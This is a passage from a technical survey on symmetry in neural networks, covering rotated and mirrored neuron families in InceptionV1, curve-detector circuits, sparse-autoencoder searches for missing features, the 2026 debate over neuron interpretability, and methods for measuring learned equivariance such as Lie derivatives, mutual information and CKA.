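A straight line looks the same after a half-turn, so the line detectors only have to cover 180 degrees. Some detectors for hatched textures repeat every 90 degrees.

*High-Low Frequency Detectors* (2021) describes a less obvious family, which the researchers had not expected to find. Fifteen neurons in the fourth layer respond to fine texture on one side and coarse or smooth texture on the other. They fire, for example, where the latticework of a microphone meets a blurred background. Each responds to a limited range of orientations, and together they cover the full 360 degrees.

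Copies of a feature at different sizes usually appear in different layers, with small circle detectors early in the network and large ones later. Enlarging a picture therefore moves activity from one layer to another instead of reordering the neurons within a layer. Such a family has a smallest and a largest member, so its transformations, unlike those of a group, cannot always be composed. Olah and colleagues still call this equivariance but acknowledge that several of their families do not fit the group-theory definition exactly.

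Other families differ in hue. A colour centre-surround neuron responds to one hue in the middle and the opposite hue around it, and InceptionV1 has versions for different hues as late as the seventh or eighth layer. Hues form a circle, so shifting every hue in an image by the same angle is also a group action, even though it moves no pixels.

Colour-contrast neurons vary in both hue and orientation, because they respond to one hue on one side and the opposite hue on the other. Here the two transformations overlap. Suppose a neuron responds to green on the left and purple on the right. Turning the picture by 180 degrees puts purple on the left, and so does moving every hue halfway round the colour wheel. In symbols:

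(hue + 180°, orientation) = (hue, orientation + 180°)

Steps of 30 degrees give 12 hues and 12 orientations. These make 144 combinations but only 72 different features, so a researcher who expected 144 neurons would wrongly conclude that half were missing.

In the middle layers, rotated copies become less prominent and mirrored pairs become common. Examples include detectors for dog snouts facing left and right, for S-shaped curves and their reflections, and for a person standing to the left or right of an animal. No rotation turns an S into its mirror image, so the S-curve detectors form a pair only under reflection. The change probably occurs because whole objects, unlike small edges, are usually upright but can face either way.

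Olah and colleagues also list families whose members aren't related by any simple operation on pixels. Examples include dog-head detectors for short and long snouts, human and dog versions of the same feature, and, in a network trained on pictures of places, neurons for different camera perspectives. These groups look like families, but researchers can't test them as they test rotated features, by rotating a photograph and predicting which neuron will respond, because they have no formula for a change like lengthening a dog's snout.

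### How the weights turn with the features

If the neurons within each of two neighbouring layers are rotated copies of one another, the weights between the layers should follow the rule for equivariant networks, W(a→b) = W(T(a)→T(b)), and depend only on how the two neurons are related. In a convolutional network, each weight is a small grid of numbers, one for each relative position, so the grid must rotate with the neurons. A positive number means the earlier neuron excites the later one from that position, and a negative number means it inhibits it. Olah and colleagues found that the weights follow this rule, at least approximately, in three kinds of circuit.

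In an invariant-to-equivariant circuit, the network builds oriented features from inputs that have no orientation. The high-low frequency detectors are an example. Judging by the weights, they don't seem to inherit their orientation from earlier oriented neurons. The strongest inputs to all of the detectors come from the same two groups of third-layer neurons, one for fine textures and one for coarse textures. When the researchers tested these groups on artificial patterns, both responded to frequency and mostly ignored orientation. The detectors differ in where they place the excitation and inhibition.

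A simplified version shows how this works. Let h be the response to fine texture and s the response to smooth texture, on the left (L) or right (R). A detector for fine texture on the left could compute

h_L − h_R − s_L + s_R

If the picture has fine texture on the left and smooth texture on the right, h_L and s_R are 1, the other two are 0, and the result is 2. Rotating the picture by 180 degrees changes the result to −2, which ReLU sets to 0. A detector with the same inputs but all four signs reversed gives 0 before the rotation and 2 after it.

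The weights in this analysis are approximate because InceptionV1 passes the signal through a narrow intermediate step between the two layers. The researchers multiplied the weights on either side of this step and ignored a ReLU in between. However, they found similar groups of inputs in other image networks that lack this step. One third-layer neuron in InceptionV1 is an exception. It already responds to a contrast between two textures, so it would be expected to excite a matching high-low frequency detector along a stripe down the middle, but its weights follow the pattern for fine texture.

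An equivariant-to-invariant circuit works in the opposite direction. Colour-contrast neurons, for example, feed a neuron that responds to a green centre surrounded by purple. At each point along the edge of a green disc on a purple background, the contrast neuron with the matching orientation excites the centre-surround neuron. Turning the picture changes which contrast neurons fire and where, but not their total effect. Olah and colleagues point out that this is the weight pattern of the high-low frequency detectors with inputs and outputs exchanged. A similar circuit, repeated at several sizes in successive layers, combines curve detectors into circle detectors.

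In an equivariant-to-equivariant circuit, the input and output features both have orientations, and the weights depend on the angle between them. The fourth layer contains simpler curve detectors that feed the ten in the fifth. If an early and a late detector have the same orientation, the 5×5 grid of weights between them is positive along the shape of the curve and zero or slightly negative around it. The late detector therefore fires when several short curves line up along a longer one. Early detectors for the opposite orientation inhibit the late detector along the same path.

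As with the arrow neurons, when four detectors are oriented at right angles, only four of the sixteen grids are independent, and the other twelve are rotated copies. Olah and colleagues chose these four detectors for their even spacing and clean weights, so this is a best-case example of the rule. They warn that some members of a family may have slightly different connections or small exceptions, which someone who studied only one member would miss.

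Weights can also depend on the difference in hue between two neurons. Between two layers of centre-surround neurons, each neuron excites neurons for the same hue in the next layer, inhibits those for slightly different hues, and has weights close to zero to those for very different hues. A circuit can also belong to different classes for different symmetries. For example, colour-contrast neurons excite a line detector when the colour changes across the line and inhibit it when the colour changes along the line, whatever the hues are, so this circuit is equivariant-to-equivariant for rotation but equivariant-to-invariant for hue.

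Mirrored families follow the same rule, with reflection in place of rotation. *Zoom In* traces left-facing and right-facing dog heads through two mirrored pathways over three layers. Within each pathway, head detectors excite neurons for a head with a neck only on the side where the head belongs. The pathways inhibit each other, and then both excite neurons that respond to a head facing either way. A simpler invariant dog detector would respond to any jumble of eyes, fur and snout. The mirrored weights show that the network also uses the head's orientation, although some parts of the head influence the later neurons more directly.

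### Testing the curve detectors

Neurons can look like rotated copies of one another without responding like them. To check this, *Curve Detectors* (Cammarata, Goh and colleagues, 2020) rotated photographs that strongly activated one curve detector and recorded the responses of the whole family. Each neuron's response formed a bell-shaped bump around its preferred orientation, and as one neuron stopped firing, the next one started.

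Rotation tests like this one don't establish what the neurons detect. For example, many of the photographs that most activate neuron 379 show clocks. The researchers therefore drew artificial curves so they could vary one property at a time. These curves raised the neuron's activation to as much as 24 standard deviations above its average on photographs. Colour and brightness made little difference. Sharp corners produced a weaker response, which grew as the researchers rounded them.

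Cammarata also sorted more than 800 photographs by hand without seeing how strongly they activated neuron 379. Clear and imperfect curves accounted for only about 55% of the neuron's expected activation, but many of the other photographs turned out to contain subtle curves that the hand-sorting had missed. Sorting photographs for all ten neurons would have taken far longer, but the rotation test is a good reason to expect similar results for the other nine.

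The artificial curves also showed that the symmetry has limits, since barely visible changes in a curve's orientation or radius sometimes shifted a neuron's activation by several standard deviations. The smooth bell shapes therefore describe the overall trend but can't predict the exact response to a particular image.

For *Curve Circuits* (2021), the same group tried to rebuild the family by setting the weights of a small network by hand, using only their account of how the natural detectors work. Simple edge filters feed detectors for lines and small curves, which feed detectors for larger curves, and every stage has rotated copies. The natural circuit has about 50,000 parameters, but the symmetry makes the job manageable because the weights for one orientation can be rotated to give those for the others. On artificial curves of many radii and orientations, the hand-made neurons responded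 approximately as the natural ones do, but they handled different colours and textures less well. The proposed mechanism is therefore sufficient to detect curves, though the natural neurons evidently do something more.

### A network forced to have sixteen copies

Olah and colleagues also trained a new network on ImageNet, loosely modelled on InceptionV1, in which half of the neurons had to come in 16 rotated copies and the other half had to be invariant to rotation. The layer corresponding to the one with InceptionV1's ten curve detectors also contained curve detectors, along with three other families they knew from InceptionV1: detectors for the boundaries of objects, for small sharp bulges, and for fur parting in a particular direction.

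They called this "a successful prediction of interpretability". They worried that researchers who look at many pictures of neurons might see families that aren't there. If the families in InceptionV1 were an illusion, or an accident of one training run, there would be no reason to expect a differently built network to learn the same ones.

The design guaranteed the 16 copies, so they are not evidence for the prediction. The prediction could have failed only on the content of the families, and the evidence for that is a visual comparison of a few large families in one layer. The researchers made no effort to tune the network, so its accuracy was, in their word, "abysmal". A network evidently does not need to classify well to learn curve detectors, so the low accuracy doesn't undermine the match, but it leaves open whether an equivariant network that classified photographs accurately would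 rely on the same features.

### Filling the holes

The ten curve detectors do not cover the circle evenly. A plot of their responses has two large gaps at the top and smaller ones at the bottom. Cammarata and Goh's team suggested that this is partly because the same layer contains "double curve" detectors, which respond to curves at two very different orientations and help fill the gaps.

In *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1*, Liv Gorton used sparse autoencoders (SAEs) to look for the missing members. The fifth layer splits into parallel branches with filters of different sizes, and most of the curve detectors are in the branch with 5×5 filters. Gorton trained an SAE on that branch, with eight times as many latents as the branch has neurons, and tested it on artificial curves like those from the earlier study. Some latents closely matched the known curve neurons. Others filled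 several of the gaps by responding to curves at orientations that no neuron responded to.

An SAE produces thousands of latents, but researchers often can't tell whether it has missed a feature because they usually have no list of the features that should exist. Here the symmetry provided that list, so Gorton could specify a missing feature by its angle, draw the curve that should activate it, and check whether anything responded.

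Gorton also examined neuron 359, a double curve detector. The SAE mainly split it into three features, one for each of the two curves and one that still responded to both. Gorton suspected that the third was a failure of the SAE, and trained two more SAEs with stronger penalties on activity. As the penalty increased, the double feature weakened and the two single features grew stronger. This supports Gorton's suspicion, but it can't establish which description matches what the network computes, because changing the penalty changes only the SAE.

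There is a similar difficulty with the new curve features. A combination of neurons can peak at an orientation where no single neuron does. For example, two equal bell curves add up to a single peak halfway between them if their centres are no more than two standard deviations apart. Some directions that fill small gaps would therefore exist even if the network made no use of them. It counts in favour of Gorton's features that the SAE found them while reconstructing ordinary photographs, without any information about rotation. (Group crosscoders, a later kind of dictionary learning, do use the rotations.)

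Gorton describes the work as a very early report and offers examples instead of a systematic survey. Later experiments showed that many features are spread across several branches. Even the feature most concentrated in the 5×5 branch had only about 80% of its weight there. Gorton argues that the features already found remain valid, but that an SAE trained on one branch will miss others. A gap that remains after such a search may still be due to the method.

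### Are single neurons enough after all?

In the search, Gorton assumed that InceptionV1 stores some features in superposition, spread over neurons that also represent other things. This idea came largely from earlier work on InceptionV1. *Zoom In* describes a neuron that responds to cat faces, cat legs and the fronts of cars, and rejects the suggestion that these share some subtle feature. It also traces a circuit in which a clean car detector, built from wheels and windows, seems to spread its signal over several dog detectors in the next layer. It concludes that the network saves neurons by storing the car feature in dog detectors, since cars and dogs rarely appear in the same place.

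Cammarata, one of those authors, now argues in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026) that superposition was the wrong explanation for InceptionV1. In the car circuit, no later neuron uses the combination of dog neurons that supposedly stores the car. The neuron for cats and cars responds to a V shape found in both, according to *Media Monitor* (2026), which summarises an article in MIT Technology Review. Cammarata blames the apparent muddle in the network's last layers on flaws in the architecture and on weak tools. After ordinary improvements to the architecture, with no change in size or training data, 99–100% of the neurons in the last layer were easy to interpret. Cammarata also trained versions across a 300-fold range of sizes. The smaller ones had broader categories, such as a single neuron for many kinds of car, but did not mix unrelated things.

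Most of the 2026 debate concerns language models. Cammarata treats a neuron's positive and negative activations as two separate "neuron poles", and estimates that in the open model Qwen3-32B about 90% of these poles have one main function and about 7% have two related ones. Cammarata calls these figures rough because they depend on how many weak activations one includes and on what counts as one function.

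*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, Anthropic, 2026) examines what a neuron adds to a model's output as well as what makes it fire. One neuron fires in connection with both the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and a Gospel, and in both cases it adds the name "John". In the cases they sampled, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less. Shone and Dunlap also found that changing a single fact usually means altering many neurons, but that these neurons generally represent related concepts. A feature can therefore be spread over many neurons without being hidden among unrelated ones.

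Other work supports the return to neurons. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) found that neurons describe a language model's computations as sparsely as SAE latents do. *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), the technical companion to Cammarata's essay, reports that neurons are sparse, easy to describe and predictable.

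Critics doubt how far this goes. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) measured how many neurons 23 open models need for each token (a word or part of a word) to keep their predictions almost unchanged. Larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons. In the Gemma 3 family, for example, the share fell from 37.9% to 21.5%, but the largest model still needed about twenty times as many neurons as the smallest. The whole computation might therefore be too large to follow even if each neuron is clear. Chris Potts of Stanford University called Cammarata's essay little more than a hunch, *Media Monitor* reports, and Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimated that people understand less than 0.01% of the best models' workings.

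These figures for language models don't show whether InceptionV1 has curve features that no single neuron represents. The orientations missing from the ten neurons could be in superposition, as Gorton supposed. Neighbouring curve detectors could also represent them jointly, which would resemble the related neurons that Shone and Dunlap found behind a single fact. It is also possible that the network doesn't use those orientations.

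Cammarata's objection to the car circuit suggests a way to test whether Gorton's features are products of the SAE: check whether later neurons use the proposed combination. For curves, we can also predict the weights from the symmetry. A circle contains curves at every orientation, so a circle detector that treats all orientations alike should receive the same excitation from a missing curve feature as from the ten known neurons, with the grid of weights rotated to the matching angle. If the weights from Gorton's features do not fit this pattern, either the features are products of the SAE or the circle detector is less symmetric than it looks.

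## Measuring whether a hidden layer respects a symmetry

Olah and colleagues found the rotated families in InceptionV1 by inspecting its neurons by hand. To study many networks, researchers need a measure that a computer can calculate. They could measure the difference between the two sides of f(gx) = g f(x), which are the activations for the transformed input and the transformed activations for the original input. To do this, they need the hidden action, the g on the right, which nobody knows for a trained network. If they guess the action, a large difference may mean that the layer ignores the symmetry, or only that they guessed wrong.

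Kvinge, Emerson and colleagues ran into this problem in their 2022 paper *In What Ways Are Deep Neural Networks Invariant*. They trained ten ordinary convolutional networks on randomly rotated digits, and all exceeded 98% accuracy. To test the hidden layers, they assumed that rotating the image rotates each feature map without moving it to another channel. Under this assumption, no layer became noticeably more equivariant after the very start of training, so they concluded that the networks achieve invariance mainly in their final layers.

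That conclusion depends on the assumed action. The four edge filters of a group convolution would fail the same test, because a quarter-turn moves each map into the next channel. Where Shahverdi and colleagues' theorem applies, every layer has some hidden action, but it may not be the assumed one. Kvinge and colleagues accounted for the channel order in networks with built-in symmetry, where they knew the order. They wrote that a measure that doesn't require specifying the hidden action would be particularly valuable.

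### Fitting the hidden action

One solution is to estimate the action from data. Lenc and Vedaldi (2014), in *Understanding image representations by measuring their equivariance and equivalence*, looked for a map M_g such that

φ(gx) ≈ M_g φ(x)

where φ(x) stands for a layer's activations on image x. The mere existence of such a map means little. If the activations contain enough information to reconstruct the image, someone could reconstruct it, transform it and run the network again, which gives M_g = φ ∘ g ∘ φ⁻¹. Lenc and Vedaldi therefore required M_g to be simple (a matrix plus a constant) and to be the same for every image.

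Even a simple map can have too many parameters to fit reliably. For a small patch of a hand-designed image descriptor, the matrix had about a million entries but there were only 1,000 training images, so ordinary least squares overfitted badly. A method that allowed only five non-zero entries per row worked best. It made no error for a half-turn, which only permutes the descriptor's components, while the less restricted methods failed to find the permutation.

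Lenc and Vedaldi then tested AlexNet, an early convolutional network for classifying photographs. They inserted an extra layer that moves the values at each position to where the transformation would send them and then mixes the channels. They trained only this layer, so that the network would classify transformed photographs correctly. AlexNet normally misclassifies 43% of ImageNet photographs, and flipping them upside down raises this to 75%. With the extra layer after the first convolution, the error on flipped photographs fell back to 43%. With it after the fifth, the error fell only to 51%. For quarter-turns, the corresponding errors were similar, at 44% and 53%. The early layers evidently keep the information in a form that a linear map can rearrange, and the later ones do so less completely.

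Mirroring the photographs left to right raised the error only to 44%, and the fitted maps barely reduced it. AlexNet had already learned to ignore this change. In the fifth layer, the researchers judged 99.6% of the channels approximately invariant to left-right mirroring, but only 18% invariant to upside-down flips.

The result depends on what the map is trained to do. From the third convolution onwards, maps trained to reproduce the activations matched them more closely than maps trained on the labels, but led to many more classification errors. A map trained on labels may therefore partly repair the activations instead of describing how they transform. *Invariance Measures for Neural Networks* (2023) also objects that the method handles only affine maps, needs a separate round of optimisation and gives results that are hard to interpret.

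Bruintjes, Motyka and van Gemert (2023), in *What Affects Learned Equivariance in Deep Image Recognition Models?*, avoid the fitting by considering only actions that turn the feature maps and move them between channels. For each channel c, they search for the channel c′ that best predicts it:

max over c′ of corr( f(gx)_c , g f(x)_c′ )

For the four edge filters, the "right" map of the turned image matches the turned "up" map perfectly, so the score is 1. The layer that stores an arrow's direction in two neurons would score lower under an eighth-turn, because that turn mixes the two neurons' values. The method works only for transformations that map the pixel grid onto itself, such as quarter-turns and whole-pixel shifts.

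### The Lie derivative

Gruver, Finzi and colleagues (2022), in *The Lie Derivative for Measuring Learned Equivariance*, assume an action and measure the response to very small transformations. They transform the input by an amount t, run the network, undo the transformation on the output, and calculate how fast the result changes as t moves away from zero:

L f(x) = d/dt [ ρ_out(g_t)⁻¹ f(ρ_in(g_t) x) ] at t = 0

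If f is equivariant, undoing the transformation on the output restores the original output exactly, so the derivative L f(x) is zero. For example, suppose a function of a point (a, b) in the plane should keep the same value when the point rotates. A small rotation changes a at the rate −b and b at the rate a. The function a² + b² then changes at the rate 2a(−b) + 2b(a) = 0, as it should. The rate for a² + 2b² is 2ab, so that function is not invariant. The local equivariance error (LEE) is the squared length of L f(x), averaged over the data and divided by the number of outputs.

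A network's error also splits into contributions from its layers. If h is one layer and f the next, then

L(f ∘ h)(x) = (L f)(h(x)) + df · (L h)(x)

where df describes how sensitive f is to its input. Each layer adds its own error, and later layers magnify or shrink it.

Gruver and colleagues used this formula to trace much of the error to aliasing. A row of 16 pixels can carry waves of up to eight cycles. If a layer keeps every second pixel, the remaining eight pixels can carry only four cycles, and a six-cycle wave takes exactly the same values on them as a two-cycle wave. Now shift the input slightly to the right. The false two-cycle wave moves to the left, three times as far. The researchers proved that, for shifts at speed v along the row, a wave with n cycles and strength H contributes

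(2πv)² (Alias(n) − n)² H²

to the squared error, where Alias(n) is the number of cycles after sampling. For the six-cycle wave, Alias(6) = −2 (the minus sign marks the reversed direction), so the middle factor is 64. Waves that the smaller grid can still carry contribute nothing.

ReLU causes aliasing even though it doesn't shrink the image. Cutting off the negative half of a smooth wave leaves sharp corners, which contain finer waves than the pixel grid can represent. Shifts by a fraction of a pixel reveal this problem, but whole-pixel shifts do not, because ReLU treats each pixel separately. In convolutional networks, much of the error came from activation functions and from steps that shrink the image. Rotation and scaling gave almost the same breakdown by layer as shifts, which suggests that aliasing is the main cause of error for all three.

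The team also measured 410 trained image classifiers and found that more accurate ones had smaller equivariance errors under shifts. Vision transformers, which process an image as a sequence of patches, have no built-in symmetry under small shifts, but convolutional networks of equal accuracy were not significantly more equivariant. Blurring the feature maps before shrinking them reduced the error, but larger models, more data and better training methods reduced it more. The learned equivariance was weaker on new images than on training images, and weakest on medical images unlike anything in the training data.

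The assumed action was right for these classifiers, because the probability of "dog" should not change when the dog moves. It is much less likely to be right for hidden layers. The published code rotates an output back if it has the shape of an image, and otherwise treats any change in the output as an error. It does not account for channels that swap places or mix.

### Mutual information

In *Measuring Learned Equivariance*, Schlesinger, Gatterbauer and Walters (2026) instead leave the action on the hidden layer unspecified. They ask whether the activations for an image and those for its transformed copy determine each other, as equivariance requires whatever the action is.

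Let Y be a layer's output for a random image and Y′ its output for the transformed image. The entropy H(Y) is the average number of bits needed to specify Y, and H(Y|Y′) is the number still needed by someone who already knows Y′. The mutual information I = H(Y) − H(Y|Y′) is the number of bits that the two outputs share. Normalized mutual information rescales it to lie between 0 and 1:

NMI = 2I / (H(Y) + H(Y′))

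If the score is below 1 for even one transformation g in the group, the layer is not equivariant under any choice of action ρ. An equivariant layer satisfies Y′ = ρ(g)Y for some ρ, and because every group action can be undone, Y = ρ(g)⁻¹Y′. Each output then determines the other, so H(Y|Y′) and H(Y′|Y) are both zero, which gives I = H(Y) = H(Y′) and NMI = 1.

Schlesinger and colleagues tried this on two standard image filters. The Sobel-X filter measures how brightness changes from left to right, and the Laplacian compares each pixel with its neighbours on all sides. They used all 65,536 possible 4×4 images whose pixels each take one of two values. To keep the number of different outputs small, they reduced each output to one of two values and added up the results in each quarter of the image.

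The Laplacian scored 1.0000 for all rotations, as expected, because it treats the four directions alike. Sobel-X scored 0.1954 for a quarter-turn and a three-quarter-turn because its output for an image doesn't determine its output for the rotated image. For example, away from the edges of the image, it gives zero both for a blank image and for one with a light top half and a dark bottom half. After a quarter-turn, it still gives zero for the blank image but not for the other one.

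For a half-turn, however, Sobel-X scored 1.0000. The half-turn swaps left and right in the image, so the response map rotates and every response changes sign. A test that checks only for a rotated map would give a large error, whereas mutual information works without specifying the sign change in advance.

The method breaks down when there are many different outputs. The researchers checked for this by shuffling the pairs, matching each output with the transformed version of some other image. For the Laplacian, real pairs shared 7.32 bits and shuffled pairs only 0.82. But when they used the 65,536 images as outputs, real and shuffled pairs both shared 16 bits, because any pairing looks like a perfect rule if every output occurs only once. A real network's activations are continuous, so almost all of them are unique.

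### Comparing tables of similarities

For real networks, Schlesinger and colleagues instead use centered kernel alignment (CKA), an existing method for comparing sets of activations. Take n images and let K be the n × n table of inner products between their activations, K_ij = ⟨y_i, y_j⟩. Make a second table K′ from the transformed images. Centre both tables, which has the same effect as first subtracting the average activations. CKA is the cosine of the angle between the centred tables when each is treated as one long list of numbers:

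CKA = ⟨K̃, K̃′⟩ / (‖K̃‖ ‖K̃′‖)

It is 1 when the two tables are the same up to a positive scale factor. (Other measures of similarity can replace the inner product.)

CKA can rule out equivariance if the hidden action is orthogonal, meaning that it preserves lengths and angles, as permutations, rotations and sign changes do. If y_i′ = ρ(g)y_i and ρ(g) is orthogonal, then

⟨y_i′, y_j′⟩ = y_iᵀ ρ(g)ᵀ ρ(g) y_j = ⟨y_i, y_j⟩

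so the tables are identical and CKA = 1. For example, the four edge filters gave two patches the activations (3, 0, 0, 1) and (3, 0, 1, 1), with inner product 10. A quarter-turn changes them to (1, 3, 0, 0) and (1, 3, 0, 1), and the inner product is still 10.

When Schlesinger and colleagues randomly relabelled the Laplacian's outputs, no information was lost and the mutual information stayed at its maximum, but CKA fell almost to chance level. They also replaced some of the outputs with squares of weighted sums. The result was exactly equivariant under a nonlinear action, and its CKA was 0.74, compared with 0.007 for Sobel-X.

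The paper justifies the condition by noting that every representation of a finite group, or of the rotations, becomes orthogonal after a suitable change of coordinates. This covers networks with built-in symmetry, because their designers can choose the coordinates. An ordinary network might learn an action that stretches some directions, and CKA would then be below 1 even if the layer were exactly equivariant. The paper assumes that learned actions are roughly orthogonal but does not prove it.

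### The equivariant network that came last

Schlesinger and colleagues compared the measures on networks that process sets of points in the plane. One network was equivariant to all rotations by design. The others were ordinary networks that were trained with rotated data, trained without it, or left untrained. In the table, lower scores mean more equivariance.

| Network | Lie-derivative error | 1 − CKA | Size of input gradient |
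|---|---|---|---|
| Equivariant by design | 0.9999 | 0.000000 | 5.92 |
| Ordinary, trained on rotated data | 0.3702 | 0.008651 | 5.92 |
| Ordinary, trained without rotations | 0.6413 | 0.042468 | 6.10 |
| Ordinary, untrained | 0.2518 | 0.460116 | 0.0083 |

CKA gives the correct order. The Lie-derivative measure puts the provably equivariant network last and the untrained one first.

The equivariant network scores badly because the measure tests for the wrong action. It tests whether the outputs stay the same, but this network's features turn with the input. The version used here divides the features' rate of change by their size. A vector (a, b) that turns with the input changes at the rate (−b, a), which has the same length, so the ratio is 1. This probably explains the score of 0.9999.

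The untrained network does well because it hardly responds to its input. Its gradient is more than 700 times smaller than the others'. Its features are nearly constant, so they barely change under rotation. Dividing by their size doesn't correct for this, because they are not close to zero. CKA avoids the problem because centring removes the constant part. Kvinge and colleagues saw something similar in 2022, when convolutional networks with random weights gave more rotation-invariant predictions than trained ones.

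This test does not overturn the comparison of 410 classifiers, which assumed the correct action. But insensitivity could have affected those results too, since a very confident classifier's probabilities move little under any small change to the input. Gruver and colleagues did find similar trends with two other measures that use larger shifts.

### What a high score leaves open

Under the stated conditions, an equivariant layer must score 1, but a layer can also score 1 trivially. A layer that gave every image a unique random number would have a perfect NMI for every transformation, for the same reason that Lenc and Vedaldi could not rely on the mere existence of a map. CKA is stricter, but raw pixels still score exactly 1 under quarter-turns, because a quarter-turn only rearranges them. A high score in an early layer may therefore just mean that the layer has kept the image mostly intact.

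Neither measure identifies the hidden action. A CKA of 1 shows that the whole layer transforms in an orderly way on the images tested, but it doesn't show which neurons, if any, are rotated copies of each other. Finding those neurons still requires a fitted map or a search through the channels.

CKA also misses aliasing. Schlesinger and colleagues rotated digits by about 115 degrees in a network with built-in symmetry, where they knew the true action and could calculate the equivariance error directly. The error was 0.13 at full resolution. Shrinking the feature map by dropping positions raised it to 0.22, but blurring the map first limited it to 0.15. CKA stayed at about 0.999 throughout, because aliasing changes every activation slightly but leaves the similarities between images almost unchanged. Shuffled pairs scored below 0.08, so the measure was working. The Lie derivative detects this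 kind of damage better, as long as the researcher knows the action.

### Two methods with other assumptions

Lin, Farrahi and Cai (2026), in *SEIS*, also don't specify the hidden action, but assume it linearly rearranges positions in the feature map. They search for combinations of positions in the original maps that correlate strongly with combinations in the transformed maps, and use the average correlation as the equivariance score. A separate invariance score is high only if the matching combinations also use the same positions.

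In the image classifier ResNet-101, the SEIS equivariance score fell from 0.94 in the early layers to 0.51 in the last. However, Schlesinger and colleagues found that SEIS detects an action that rotates the grid but counts one that mixes channels as lost information. The later layers of ResNet-101 could therefore either lose geometric information or store more of it in the relations between channels.

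Moskalev, Sepliarskaia and colleagues (2022), in *LieGG*, try to recover the symmetry itself without being told what it is. They assume that the output is invariant and that the symmetry is continuous, so that it can be built up from tiny steps. If a tiny step changes the input x by hx, where h is an unknown matrix, invariance requires

Σ_ij (∂F/∂x_i) h_ij x_j = 0

at every data point. These equations are linear in h, so standard software can solve them. For F = a² + b² − 1 on the unit circle, they become h₁₁a² + (h₁₂ + h₂₁)ab + h₂₂b² = 0, and the only solutions have h₁₁ = h₂₂ = 0 and h₁₂ = −h₂₁, which generate the rotations. On rotated digits, a six-layer network had learned a fairly clean rotation, while the symmetry learned by a two-layer network also contained some scaling and shearing.

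LieGG ranked the equivariant point network first, as CKA did. But when Schlesinger and colleagues applied LieGG to features that rotate with the input, it found no symmetry, because those features are not invariant. LieGG also can't detect a group made up only of quarter-turns, because such a group contains no arbitrarily small rotations.

### What makes networks more equivariant

Bruintjes and colleagues used their channel-matching score to test what affects equivariance. On small photographs, training with random crops increased equivariance to shifts in the middle and later layers, while mirroring the photographs had no clear effect. Narrower networks scored higher than wider ones, perhaps because a network with few channels has to use them efficiently. This result is more convincing because wider networks offer more candidates for the best match and so would be expected to score higher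 by chance.

Changing the task made less difference. One network learned to classify upright digits, another classified digits in all four orientations, and a third also predicted the orientation. Rotation equivariance was about the same in all three until the late layers. Even upright digits contain edges at many angles, which may be enough to produce rotated filters. In the early and middle layers, equivariance was much higher than invariance, which suggests that the networks learned rotated copies in separate channels, as InceptionV1 did. Part of this gap comes from the method, because equivariance is scored by the best match among all the channels, which can never be worse than a channel's match with itself.

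Bruintjes and colleagues also found that convolutional networks were more equivariant than vision transformers in their intermediate layers. This is compatible with the results of Gruver and colleagues, who compared final predictions. The vision transformer had the highest rotation score of all the networks after its final pooling step, despite low scores in earlier layers. A network's output can evidently be nearly invariant even when its intermediate features are not very equivariant.

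Lin and colleagues found that training on slightly rotated, shifted and rescaled images made ResNet-18, a smaller relative of ResNet-101, more equivariant and more invariant. In the deepest layer, the equivariance score was about 0.62 with these images and 0.45 without them, and the invariance score was 0.41 instead of 0.28. So the network did not have to discard geometric information to become more invariant.

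Schlesinger and colleagues made the broadest comparison, covering six tasks: recognising images, colouring black-and-white images, and predicting fluid flow and mechanical stress, each of the last two on both a grid and a set of points. They trained several kinds of network without built-in rotation symmetry, ten times each with and without rotated data. Training on rotated data increased CKA in the final layer on most tasks. They argue that comparing networks of the same design cancels out most of the error from non-orthogonal actions, although training on rotated data could make the action more nearly orthogonal.

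Colourization was the exception, with no increase in final-layer CKA. The researchers suggest that this task depends more on texture than on position.

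## Networks that learn a symmetry from transformed data

A network trained on photographs and their mirror images can learn to give a picture and its reflection the same label. Training only rewards the correct output, so it takes a further argument to show that the hidden layers contain mirrored features, such as a detector for left-facing snouts and a matching one for right-facing snouts. Most of that argument is about how many different sets of weights can compute the same function.

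### Why a symmetric output constrains the hidden layers

The theorem of Shahverdi and colleagues assumes that the network's weights are identifiable. This means that the function they compute determines them, except for relabellings of the hidden layers such as renumbering neurons. If any other weights compute the same function, exactly one such relabelling must turn the first set of weights into the second.

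The proof is easiest to follow for a network with one hidden layer, f(x) = W₂σ(W₁x), where σ is the activation function. If f is equivariant, then transforming the input and undoing the transformation on the output gives back f:

f(x) = ρ_out(g)⁻¹ f(ρ_in(g)x) = [ρ_out(g)⁻¹W₂] σ([W₁ρ_in(g)] x)

The square brackets contain a new set of weights that computes the same function as the old one. If the weights are identifiable, the new set must be a relabelling of the old, so there is a matrix P(g) with

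W₁ρ_in(g) = P(g)W₁ and W₂P(g) = ρ_out(g)W₂

These equations mean that each layer is equivariant, with P(g) as the hidden action. In a deeper network, the same step changes only the first and last weights. Each middle matrix Wᵢ is unchanged, so it must equal its relabelled version, which gives WᵢPᵢ₋₁(g) = Pᵢ(g)Wᵢ. The matrices also compose correctly, with P(g₂g₁) = P(g₂)P(g₁), because both sides are relabellings that account for the change g₂g₁ makes to the weights, and only one relabelling can.

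For example, swapping x₁ and x₂ in tanh(2x₁ + x₂) + tanh(x₁ + 2x₂) swaps the values of the two hidden neurons, so their sum stays the same.

The activation function determines which relabellings are possible. With tanh, a smooth S-shaped function, reversing the signs of a neuron's incoming and outgoing weights does not change the network's output, because tanh(−x) = −tanh(x).

| Activation function | What a relabelling can do | Is the identifiability assumption proved? |
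|---|---|---|
| Tanh | Permute neurons and reverse signs | Yes |
| High powers of x | Permute neurons and rescale them | Yes, if the power is large enough for the network's size |
| ReLU | Permute neurons and rescale them by positive numbers | Only in part |
| GELU (a smoothed ReLU) | Permute neurons | No |

For tanh, the hidden action therefore maps single neurons to single neurons, possibly with the sign reversed. Every neuron that affects the output has a counterpart for each transformation, so a researcher can find the whole family by comparing individual neurons.

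The theorem also rules out some symmetries. Suppose a tanh network receives the coordinates of one point in the plane, and its output must not change when the point rotates about the origin by any angle. Each neuron in the first layer responds along one direction. Every rotation would have to map these directions onto one another, which is impossible for a finite number of directions. The network can therefore only approximate the symmetry, unless its output is constant.

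### Idle neurons, ReLU pairs and other gaps

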